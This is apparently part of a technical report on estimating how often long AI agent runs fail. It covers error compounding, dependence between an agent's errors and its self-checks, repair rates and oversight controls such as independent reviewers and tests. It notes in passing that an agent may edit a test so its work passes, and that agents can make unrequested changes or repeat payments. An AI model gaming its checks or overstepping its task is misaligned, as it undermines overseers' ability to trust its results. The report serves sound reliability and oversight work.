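Many models that check their own work without reasoning first can fairly be described as having high dependence. Here, k is the chance that the model misses an error presented as someone else's, and the conditional probability is the chance that it misses the same error in its own turn. Tsui's "blind spot" compares the success rates in these two cases, so it is the same quantity as a. Its average of 64.5% is above THERP's high level of 50%. This figure does not apply to reasoning models, which had little or no blind spot on Tsui's short problems.

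A self-check can be poor even when a, the degree of dependence, is low. Small models corrected at most 10.8% of their own uncorrected errors, even when Tsui presented those errors as a user's. The check's failure rate, k, is then about 0.9, which leaves little room for dependence to raise it. Judging a self-check requires both numbers, and nobody has measured both for long tasks.

In human reliability analysis, when several checkers review the same work in turn, analysts using SPAR-H assume at least moderate dependence for a third error and at least high dependence for a fourth. Whaley and Kelly restrict this rule to checkers who look over the operator's shoulder and whose relationship with the operator could affect their judgement. An agent that reviews its work with the original reasoning still in the context is at least as close to that work as such a checker.

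Assuming high dependence would still give the agent's review substantial credit. If k is 0.1, as for the inspector in the generator example, the chance of missing an error rises to 0.55, so the review catches 45% of errors (own calculation). The coding agents in *FeatureArc* noticed and repaired an earlier error in only about 3.5% of the stages that followed a failure. It is more cautious to give an unmeasured review no credit, which is equivalent to assuming complete dependence.

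Some analysts also set a minimum for combined error probabilities, in case they have underestimated dependence. He and colleagues list a British limit of 1 in 10,000 for a single operator. An agent with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a self-check that supposedly misses 1 error in 100 would have a combined failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of that limit. To support a rate that low, an analyst would need to count the errors that got past the check, because multiplying the two rates assumes the independence that the analyst is trying to establish.

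## Calculating the chance that a whole run fails

Users need to know how often whole runs fail, but most experiments measure how often single steps fail. Calculating the first rate from the second depends on what makes a run fail. In some tasks, a single error is enough. In others, an error does harm only if a check misses it. In a third kind, it does harm only if the agent fails to repair it in time. Dependence between steps has opposite effects on the first two kinds, so an analyst has to decide which kind applies before using any value of *a*.

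### Independent steps

Suppose a run has N steps that must all be right, and each is right with probability p regardless of what happened before it. The run then succeeds with probability p^N. At p = 0.99, a run of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time.

The formula can also be solved for length. The number of steps an agent can take while keeping a success probability of s is

N = ln(s) / ln(p)

At p = 0.99, the agent has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps and a 90% chance of completing about 10. Raising p to 0.999 extends the 50% horizon, the number of steps it has a 50% chance of completing, to 693 (own calculations). When errors are rare, the horizon is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − p), so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times as long. The calculation is valid only if p and N use the same definition of a step.

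### LeCun's argument that errors must compound

In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun used this formula to argue that language models which write one token at a time are "doomed". If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. Training can reduce e but not to zero. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) traces the formula to a 2022 paper by LeCun.

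LeCun's slide, quoted in PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, includes the condition "assuming independence of errors". According to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025), LeCun later called this a strong assumption. But the formula doesn't require independence if e is the chance of an error when everything so far has been right. It then holds however strongly errors affect one another after the first, as long as e stays the same as the answer grows and nothing written later repairs an error.

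A reply to the forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* disputes the second assumption. A model that reasons in writing can write a wrong answer and then correct it, so the chance of a correct final answer can rise as the text gets longer. A defender of LeCun answered that long outputs still drift from the human text a model was trained on, which makes later predictions less reliable. The original poster agreed that outputs drift but denied that this makes them false or incoherent, since a passage can be very unlike anything in the training data and still make sense.

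Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the first assumption. They argue that a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, carry most of the risk, while the rest become easier to predict as the text accumulates. With K key tokens among n, their formula is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^K × (1 − e_other)^(n − K)

If each token had a 1% chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer would be correct about once in 23,000 attempts. If only 20 key tokens could be wrong, each with a 5% chance, the answer would be correct 36% of the time (own calculations).

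This formula avoids exponential decay only if K grows more slowly than n. Arbuzov and colleagues assume it does, but their main evidence is that about 9% of the tokens in natural text are key. If that share is constant, K is proportional to n and the decay is still exponential, though slower. They have not fitted the formula to data.

Miranda accepts the algebra behind LeCun's formula and treats its assumptions as an empirical question, to be settled by comparing the formula with a model in which errors can be repaired. The formula gives a poor estimate for an agent that repairs many of its errors, but it is exact when the error rate is constant and the first error makes the run fail.

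### Constant failure rates over longer tasks

The research organisation METR measures the length of a task by the time a human would need to complete it. Its 50% horizon for an agent is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task has a 25% chance of completing one twice as long. The horizons for success rates s₁ and s₂ have the ratio ln(s₁)/ln(s₂). This predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, near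 the measured 15, and a 99% horizon of about 51 seconds (own calculations).

Less than a year later, Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard was probably not constant. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter for whether the hazard rises or falls. A value of 1 means a constant hazard, and a lower value means a falling one. The values clustered around 0.6 for agents, and the value for humans was about 0.37. At 0.6, an agent with a 59-minute half-life has a 99% horizon of 3 seconds, compared with 51 seconds under a constant hazard (own calculation). METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99% horizons twenty times as long. The data are therefore very weak evidence about the task lengths at which agents are highly reliable.

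A falling curve also does not show that the hazard falls during a task. Suppose an agent fails at a rate of 0.1% per minute on half of all tasks and 5% per minute on the other half. The average hazard is 2.6% in the first minute but 0.13% after 100 minutes, because nearly all the surviving attempts are then at easy tasks (own calculations). No task's hazard has changed. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, and Zhao (2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*) proved that a Weibull value of 0.6 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task.

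Running each task more than once supplies some of the missing information. If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time if the tasks are equally hard, and 50% of the time if the agent always solves half of them and never solves the rest. Zhao applied this idea to METR's records and found no evidence of a falling hazard. A strict comparison of runs from different batches pointed to a rising hazard in all five frontier models in an older data release and in three of five in a newer one. In the newer release, that evidence of a rising hazard disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that humans had been timed on.

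This analysis assumes that the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task. Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple calculations, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another. Qwen3-8B, with thinking on, attempted 100 chains eight times each at 24 steps and at 48 steps, with the same first 24 steps in both versions. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the chain continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps instead of 48. Much of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, even though these added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B.

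Qwen3-8B completed 87% of the 24-step chains, so it would complete 76% of 48-step chains if its steps were independent and had a constant error rate, as p^N assumes. Based on Zhao's figures, the actual rate was at most 22% (own calculations). A value of p measured in short tests may therefore be far too high for a long run, even if the steps themselves look the same.

Other tasks come closer to a constant rate. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three shapes of decline in 10,664 agent runs with nine models. The geometric curve p^N fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In most of the others, success stayed near 100% up to a critical length and then dropped, which a short test would not reveal. Success declined most steeply in a cipher task where one wrong edit spoiled everything after it.

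A hazard per minute of human time also cannot simply be converted into a hazard per step. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) found that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25.

### When every step must be right

If one error ruins the run, the only thing that matters is when the first error occurs. Let hₜ be the chance that step t fails when all the steps before it were right. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that the chance of an error-free run is then exactly

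(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_N)

This holds however the steps depend on one another. Errors after the first don't change the chance of an error-free run, because the run has already failed whether the agent makes ten more errors or none. The calculation therefore doesn't need the degree of dependence, as long as each step's error rate is measured on histories with no earlier errors.

Average error rates include steps taken after earlier errors, so multiplying the average success rates can understate the chance of an error-free run. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu and colleagues give a simple model of self-conditioning in which every earlier error adds to the current error rate. They have not fitted it to data, but it shows how large the mistake can be. If the error rate is 1% after a clean history and the average rate grows by 2% of its value at each step,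 the average reaches 7.1% at step 100. Multiplying the average success rates gives a 4% chance of an error-free run. The correct figure is 0.99^100, or 37%, because every step in an error-free run follows a clean history (own calculations).

Positive dependence between errors raises the chance of an error-free run when the average error rate is held fixed, because the errors fall in fewer runs. In 20-step runs with an average error rate of 5% per step, independent errors would leave 36% of runs error-free. If the same number of errors instead filled every step of one run in twenty, 95% of runs would be error-free (own calculations).

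For two steps with the same error rate e, and a correlation ρ between their outcomes, Lin and colleagues' formula becomes

P(both right) = (1 − e)² + ρe(1 − e)

The last term is the covariance of the two outcomes. In this case, ρ also equals the degree of dependence *a* when k is the average error rate.

*Beyond pass@1* reaches the opposite conclusion. Khanal and colleagues argue that positively correlated errors make long runs fail more often than independent ones, and give the bound

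P(all right) ≤ exp(−eT − cT(T − 1)/2)

where T is the number of steps and c the covariance between the errors at any two steps. Two steps are enough to check it. Let e be 0.1 and c be 0.04. Both steps fail with probability 0.1² + 0.04 = 0.05, and exactly one fails with probability 0.10. That leaves 0.85 for both being right. The bound is exp(−0.24), or 0.79, so the true value lies above it (own calculations). A smaller covariance of 0.01 also breaks the bound, with a true value of 0.82 against a limit of 0.81.

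Khanal and colleagues show correctly that positive correlation makes the number of errors vary more from run to run, but the last step of their derivation is mistaken. They infer that fewer runs will have no errors. If the average number of errors is fixed, greater variation usually means more runs with no errors, as well as more runs with many.

Their measurements do not support the claim either. They report that some models' success fell faster than a geometric curve predicts. Mistral Nemo, for example, dropped from 53.5% on short tasks to 12.1% on medium ones, compared with their prediction of 28.6%. But if the longer tasks were also harder, success would drop in the same way without any correlation between errors. Across their ten models, average success was 50.5% on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes and 52.1% on longer ones, whereas geometric decay predicts a clear fall.

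Lin and colleagues found that both models they tested on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, were more likely to get a step right if they had made no earlier error. Multiplying the average success rates of the steps underestimated the chance that every step would succeed, except in the shortest runs. In separate tests on chains of questions, they found a positive correlation in only one of four conditions, and the evidence for it was weak.

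When steps depend only weakly on each other, it makes little difference whether the calculation uses the error rate after a correct step or the average error rate. In the state-tracking data from Guo and colleagues, the error rate after a correct step is 3.1%, which implies an average of about 3.3%. Over 60 steps, the first rate gives a 15% chance of success and the second gives 13% (own calculations).

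The cleanest way to estimate the error rate per step is to divide the number of first errors by the number of steps that agents took with no earlier error. Few such steps occur late in a run. At a 3% error rate per step, only 48 of 1,000 runs would still be free of error after 100 steps (own calculation), so even a large test provides little data on the error rate at that point.

### When a check must also fail

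Dependence makes failure more likely when a failure requires two things to go wrong. Suppose that an agent makes an error in 5% of steps and that a check misses 10% of errors. If the two are independent, an error goes undetected in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%, of steps. Under THERP's formula for high dependence, the check's miss rate for the agent's own errors rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.55, so an error goes undetected in 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.0275, or 2.75%, of steps.

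Over 100 steps, the chance that at least one error gets through rises from 39% to 94%, if the steps are independent of each other. A second check with the same miss rate would widen the gap. Two independent checks let an error through in 0.05% of steps. If each check depends strongly on the failure before it, the figure is 1.5%, thirty times as high (own calculations).

The table compares the two structures, using two required steps with an average error rate of 5% each, and one step with a check.

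| Structure | What causes failure | Failure if independent | Failure under high dependence (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two required steps | Either step is wrong | 0.0975 | 0.0738 |
| One step and one check | The step is wrong and the check misses it | 0.005 | 0.0275 |

High dependence cuts the failure rate of the required steps by about a quarter, and makes the checked step fail 5.5 times as often (own calculations). Most agents' tasks combine required steps with checks. For example, a program may need twenty correct functions, each with its own test. The analyst should first calculate the failure rate of each checked function, including dependence, and then combine those rates.

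If the miss rate was measured on the agent's own errors, with its reasoning in the context, the rate already includes the dependence between the error and the check. Applying *a* as well would count that dependence twice.

### Adding repair

Many errors neither ruin a run at once nor meet a single check. The agent carries on with a wrong value or a damaged file, and later either repairs it or does something that it cannot undo. A model with three states can represent this:

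- **Clean.** The run contains no unrepaired error. At each step it becomes contaminated with probability q.
- **Contaminated.** The context or the environment contains an unrepaired error. At each step the run fails with probability b, returns to the clean state with probability r, and otherwise stays contaminated.
- **Failed.** The run can no longer succeed.

Carried errors and self-conditioning raise b, since both can turn one mistake into lasting damage. Anchoring lowers r.

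A contaminated run must eventually leave that state if it goes on long enough. The chance that it leaves by failing is

b / (b + r)

If b is 0.05 and r is 0.10, one contamination in three ends in failure. If r is 0.50, one in eleven does. When contaminations are short compared with the time between them, the chance of failure over N steps is approximately

1 − [1 − qb/(b + r)]^N

This approximation treats every contamination as if it were settled immediately. The table compares it with exact results for a 100-step run that begins clean, with q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 (own calculations).

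| Repair rate r | Contaminations that end in failure | Failed by step 100 | Failed or still contaminated | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 89% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.10 | 33% | 56% | 64% | 63% |
| 0.50 | 9% | 23% | 27% | 24% |

The third and fourth columns differ because some runs end with an error that has not yet caused failure. If the user needs a correct final file, those runs have failed too, so the fourth column is the relevant one.

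Repair changes how fast a run's chance of success declines more than it changes the shape of the decline. After the first few steps, runs in this model fail at a nearly constant rate, about 0.9% per step when r is 0.10 and 0.26% when r is 0.50 (own calculations). This weakens the conclusion in Ord's 2025 paper that a constant hazard suggests agents are poor at recovering from mistakes, because an agent that repairs ten out of eleven errors would also have a nearly constant hazard.

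Success levels off as runs get longer only if every error can be repaired. Miranda's alternative to LeCun's formula has just two states, on track and off track, with some chance of returning. Without a failed state, the share of runs on track settles at r/(q + r), which is 77% for r = 0.10 and 94% for r = 0.50, however long the run (own calculations). LeCun's conclusion that success must approach zero therefore still holds with repair, as long as each step carries a constant risk of an error that cannot be undone. An agent that can send emails or delete files carries such a risk.

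The model assumes that a repaired run behaves like one that never had an error, though the text of the old error may still be in the context. It also treats all errors as equally serious and equally easy to repair. Finally, it assumes that all three rates are constant, which Zhao's experiment gives reason to doubt.

### Which of these rates researchers have measured

No study appears to have measured q, b and r for the same agent on the same tasks. The 3.1% from Guo and colleagues is close to the table's value for q, but it was measured after a correct step, and the steps before that one may have contained errors. Duan and colleagues' count of errors on computer tasks also includes errors made after earlier errors.

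The data on repair are better, because they include the share of errors that agents repaired. An r of 0.10 in the table corresponds to a share of 67%, almost the same as the 65.9% that Duan and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on desktop tasks. An r of 0.50 corresponds to 91%. The timing fits less well, since the median repair takes five steps in the model with r = 0.10 (own calculation), while desktop agents typically needed two. Agents probably repair some errors quickly and others hardly ever, which a single value of r cannot represent.

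The least certain input is b. *Failure as a Process* finds that the point of no recovery typically comes one step after the decisive error. Estimating b from that gap would make it too high, because the gap comes only from runs that failed.

An analyst who has no estimate of b can use the share of errors left unrepaired in place of b/(b + r). With q = 0.03 and 65.9% of errors repaired, this approximation gives a 64% chance of failure over 100 steps (own calculation). That figure is probably too high for tasks that can tolerate some unrepaired errors.

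## Choosing measures that weaken the dependence

An error can affect later steps in three ways, and a measure that prevents one may not prevent the others. The model may read the error in the transcript and continue the pattern. It may build on a false claim that it has stored in a plan, a note or a file. Finally, a gap in the knowledge encoded in its weights can both cause an error and keep the same model from noticing it when checking the work.

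### Shortening the transcript

The simplest measure is to show the model only its most recent turns, so that it sees fewer of its old mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tests this on the running sum with Gemma3 12B. The fewer turns the model saw, the longer it kept adding correctly. But a shorter context can itself improve accuracy, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from removing errors.

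The running sum suits trimming because each new total depends only on the last total and the new word. But if a total is wrong, it stays in the window while the model loses the earlier words it could have used to recalculate it. Trimming can therefore reduce fresh errors while making carried errors harder to repair. It does more harm in tasks that need older information. Pai and Xian's model usually began to loop or stopped early when it lost its earlier reasoning, and an agent that repeats finished work probably has too short a window. Trimming also offers less benefit with models such as Qwen3, which did not self-condition on the running sum with thinking on.

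Majority voting keeps the transcript but has the model answer each step several times, and a program takes the most common answer. If each of five answers had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time (own calculation). But the five answers share a history, so an error in it can push them all the same way. When the researchers gave Gemma3 12B enough votes to use as many tokens as written reasoning would, voting helped only marginally and did not match the reasoning. Voting can remove random slips, but more votes will not help if they agree on wrong answers.

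According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the vast majority of popular agents handle a long history by having a language model write a summary that replaces the conversation. An error can survive the summarising, because the summary may state a wrong result as fact and omit the text that cast doubt on it.

A summary can also introduce errors. *Slipstream* (2026) describes a coding agent that had to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the calls everywhere, so the agent made changes the user had not requested. Such a failure produces no error message. Most of the deviations appeared within the first few steps after the summary, so an analyst should compare those steps with the original instructions.

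*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) proposes checking each entry in a summary against the history and deleting those the history does not support. This made agents more reliable across repeated runs in all four combinations of two models and two benchmarks, without increasing the agents' token use. However, the history includes any false statements the agent made earlier, and these may well count as support for entries that repeat them, so the method is better suited to errors that the summary adds than to errors the agent had already made.

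Summarising also takes time. In tests of small models, *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) reports that replacing old turns with a summary, instead of cutting them, raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on questions about its past sessions from 51.5% to 57.7%. But each summary took a median of 161 seconds, and summarising gave no benefit when sessions were limited to 45 minutes. Faster hardware would shorten the delay.

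### Correcting stored beliefs

For each of their 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues recorded which controls could have observed the error and reached the part of the system it affected. They also recorded the most direct control for each run.

| Control | What it does | Runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | Reads the evidence that the agent did not use | 74% | 11 |
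| Task contract | Fixes the goal and permitted actions before the run | 67% | 17 |
| Environment check | Compares a belief with the environment before the agent acts on it | 43% | 17 |
| Stall rule | Stops an agent that is making no progress | 40% | 14 |
| Provenance | Attaches a source to every stored fact | 38% | 20 |
| Tests | Compare the output with known requirements | 21% | 8 |

These figures are judgements Claude made while annotating records of past runs. Nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The shares add up to more than 100% because several controls could have addressed the same error. The 74% for the judge is probably the most optimistic figure, since it assumes the judge uses the evidence well, and in 44 of the 95 runs a check had already approved something wrong.

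Recording provenance works best against invented facts. If an agent may store a fact only with the observation it came from, it cannot store a lookup result it never obtained. The rule makes notes longer and does not help when an agent misreads a genuine source. The rule has failed if the stated source is the agent's own earlier message or does not contain the stored fact.

An environment check requires an extra tool call, so it is most worthwhile before an action that the agent cannot undo. The check can fail if the agent examines the wrong thing, as the Gemini agent did when it ran its final check on the wrong directory. A program that checked the location named in the task would have exposed the mistake.

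A task contract protects against a different kind of false belief. In 10 runs, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the other agents never saw the real question. Comparing the team's instructions with the user's original request would reveal this. But someone has to write the contract's conditions in advance, and an agent may meet all of them and still produce something the user cannot use.

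Restarting from a saved state removes everything the agent has come to believe since that point. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. Restarting also requires another control to detect the error and show how far back to go, which is often most of the run because errors tend to occur early.

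Restoring the agent does not reverse actions in outside systems. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that restored agents can repeat actions they had already completed, including payments. Their own sample could not show this problem because the runs took place in sandboxes. If an agent repeats a mistake after a restart, the cause is probably in the saved plan or the model's weights, and further restarts are unlikely to help.

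### Changing the reviewer

A reviewer with a fresh context sees the finished work but not the conversation that produced it. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of its own work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were correct. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% and reviews in the original session 27.1%, which was not a statistically significant difference. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh-session review.

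A fresh context removes the transcript but leaves the weights unchanged. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how shared weights affect the checking of real model errors. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged its own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

Some of this could be general leniency, so Jin and colleagues also had every model judge the other models' wrong answers, without saying who had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how easy each error was to accept, a model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At those ratios, a model that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept 78% to 93% of its own (own calculation).

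Even when the models solved the question again without seeing their wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. Anchoring to the earlier text cannot explain these repeats. The models were small and the visual task was difficult, so the rates may not apply to a frontier model reviewing code.

A check by the same model can still help if it brings in new evidence. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a verifier can look up a source or recompute a value that the original attempt left unchecked. Jin and colleagues tried a version of this by having the model name a small visible difference between its answer and a rival one. A fresh copy of the model, which saw neither answer, then reported what the image showed. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but overturned 12.1% of the right ones.

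Using a different model changes the weights as well. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of questions. Checking helped least when a model judged its own answers, and most when it judged those of another model family. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from other models whose solutions were more similar to their own. Checking also helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions. A finished Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as stating it.

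A verifier's ability matters, as well as its difference from the model it checks. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 marked almost every step of difficult mathematical proofs as correct and could not find the errors of stronger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both did worst at finding errors in Gemini's work, so Gemini's poor result on its own work may reflect harder errors rather than a blind spot.

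In a follow-up experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had other companies' models review the same 30 pieces. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, not significantly above Claude's 28.6% in a fresh session. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0%. Together, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, not from its being different from Claude.

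Song's counts also allow a rough estimate of the dependence between the two reviewers. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors and 69% of those that Claude missed. With *k* at 57%, *a* is about 28% (own calculation). Some of this dependence probably arises because certain errors are hard for any reviewer to catch. Song could not verify the original records of Claude's reviews, and the errors were planted, so the figure does not measure how often GPT-5.4 would miss mistakes that Claude makes unprompted.

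A second model adds running costs and false alarms. Song's outside reviewers sometimes reported that features or tools in Claude's work did not exist, possibly because the reviewers' training data did not include them. A reviewer can also fail by approving nearly everything.

A deterministic test, such as a program that compares a total with a bank statement, always gives the same verdict on the same input. It shares neither a transcript nor weights with the agent, but its independence also depends on who wrote it. In *FeatureArc*, the agents' own tests missed about 70% of defective stages. Someone has to write the test, and it can catch only the errors it covers. The measure has failed if the test passes work in which users or separate tests later find defects, or if the agent has edited the test to make it pass.

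### Training for recovery and choosing when to intervene

Training can make the agent itself better at repairing errors. *ReflectPO* describes a method that returns a failed or looping run to a saved point, adds a hint from a stronger model, and lets the agent continue. The training step leaves out the hint so the agent learns to recover without it. The average score on two tool-use benchmarks rose from 39.6 to 45.4 for Qwen3-8B and from 33.2 to 36.6 for Qwen3-4B.

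Much of this gain came from improving how training assigned credit to individual actions. That change alone raised the 8B model's score to 43.2, which leaves about 2 of the nearly 6 points for practice at recovery (own calculation). The full method repaired 2.49 percentage points more erroneous steps than ordinary reinforcement learning, which had barely changed the original repair rate of 18.74%. It therefore still left almost four in five erroneous steps unrepaired (own calculation). The method also requires environments that can save and restore their full state.

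Another option is to help only when the agent is unlikely to recover by itself. Duan and colleagues built ReCoF, which predicts whether the agent will repair an error from the task's goal and up to five recent steps. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for repaired and unrepaired errors, was 73% to 74% for each of the three desktop models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, ReCoF's score was only 1.3 points higher than that of a language model asked directly for the prediction.

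Of every 100 errors that Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes, about 34 go unrepaired. At the measured rates, ReCoF would flag 22 of these, miss 12, and raise about 8 false alarms (own calculations). But the predictor starts from an error someone has already located, so it cannot help with errors nobody has noticed. Duan and colleagues also did not test whether intervening after a warning improves the outcome.

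### A worked choice for a 50-step task

Suppose an agent has to enter 50 invoices into a company's accounts, one per step. It copies each amount and chooses an expense category, and a single wrong entry makes the run fail. In trials, the agent gets 2% of entries wrong when all the earlier ones are right. Of these errors, 60% are wrong amounts and 40% are wrong categories. Without checks, 64% of runs would fail (1 − 0.98^50).

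No invoice depends on an earlier one, so the agent can start each step with only its instructions, the list of categories and the new invoice. This keeps errors from spreading through the transcript, with almost no drawback. The calculation doesn't count this benefit separately, because the 2% should come from trials with the same short context. The program loads the category list from the company's file at every step, so the agent can't carry forward a wrong version.

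A second program compares each amount with the bank's record and returns any mismatch to the agent. This test uses neither the model nor its transcript, so the analyst may treat it as independent. If it catches every wrong amount and the agent corrects them all, 0.8% of entries remain wrong. The program cannot check categories, because the bank's record does not contain them.

The remaining errors need a reviewer. Suppose a different model of similar ability missed 40% of planted category errors. The table shows the effect of several assumptions, all calculated on the basis that reviews never make a correct entry wrong (own calculations).

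| Safeguards | Wrong entries left | Runs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 64% |
| Bank comparison | 0.8% | 33% |
| Bank comparison and a fresh copy of the same model, given no credit | 0.8% | 33% |
| Bank comparison and a different model, assuming high dependence | 0.56% | 24% |
| Bank comparison and a different model, assuming independence | 0.32% | 15% |

The analyst should report 33%. A fresh copy of the same model may well put an invoice in the same wrong category, so the analyst should not count its review as lowering the failure rate until someone has measured it on this agent's errors. A different model is more promising, but its 40% miss rate comes from planted errors, and there is no evidence yet for treating it as independent. The company can use the 24% to help decide whether to pay for that review. To claim a failure rate below 33%, it would have to collect real category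 errors from the agent and count how many the second model misses. The analyst could then multiply that miss rate directly by the 0.8%.
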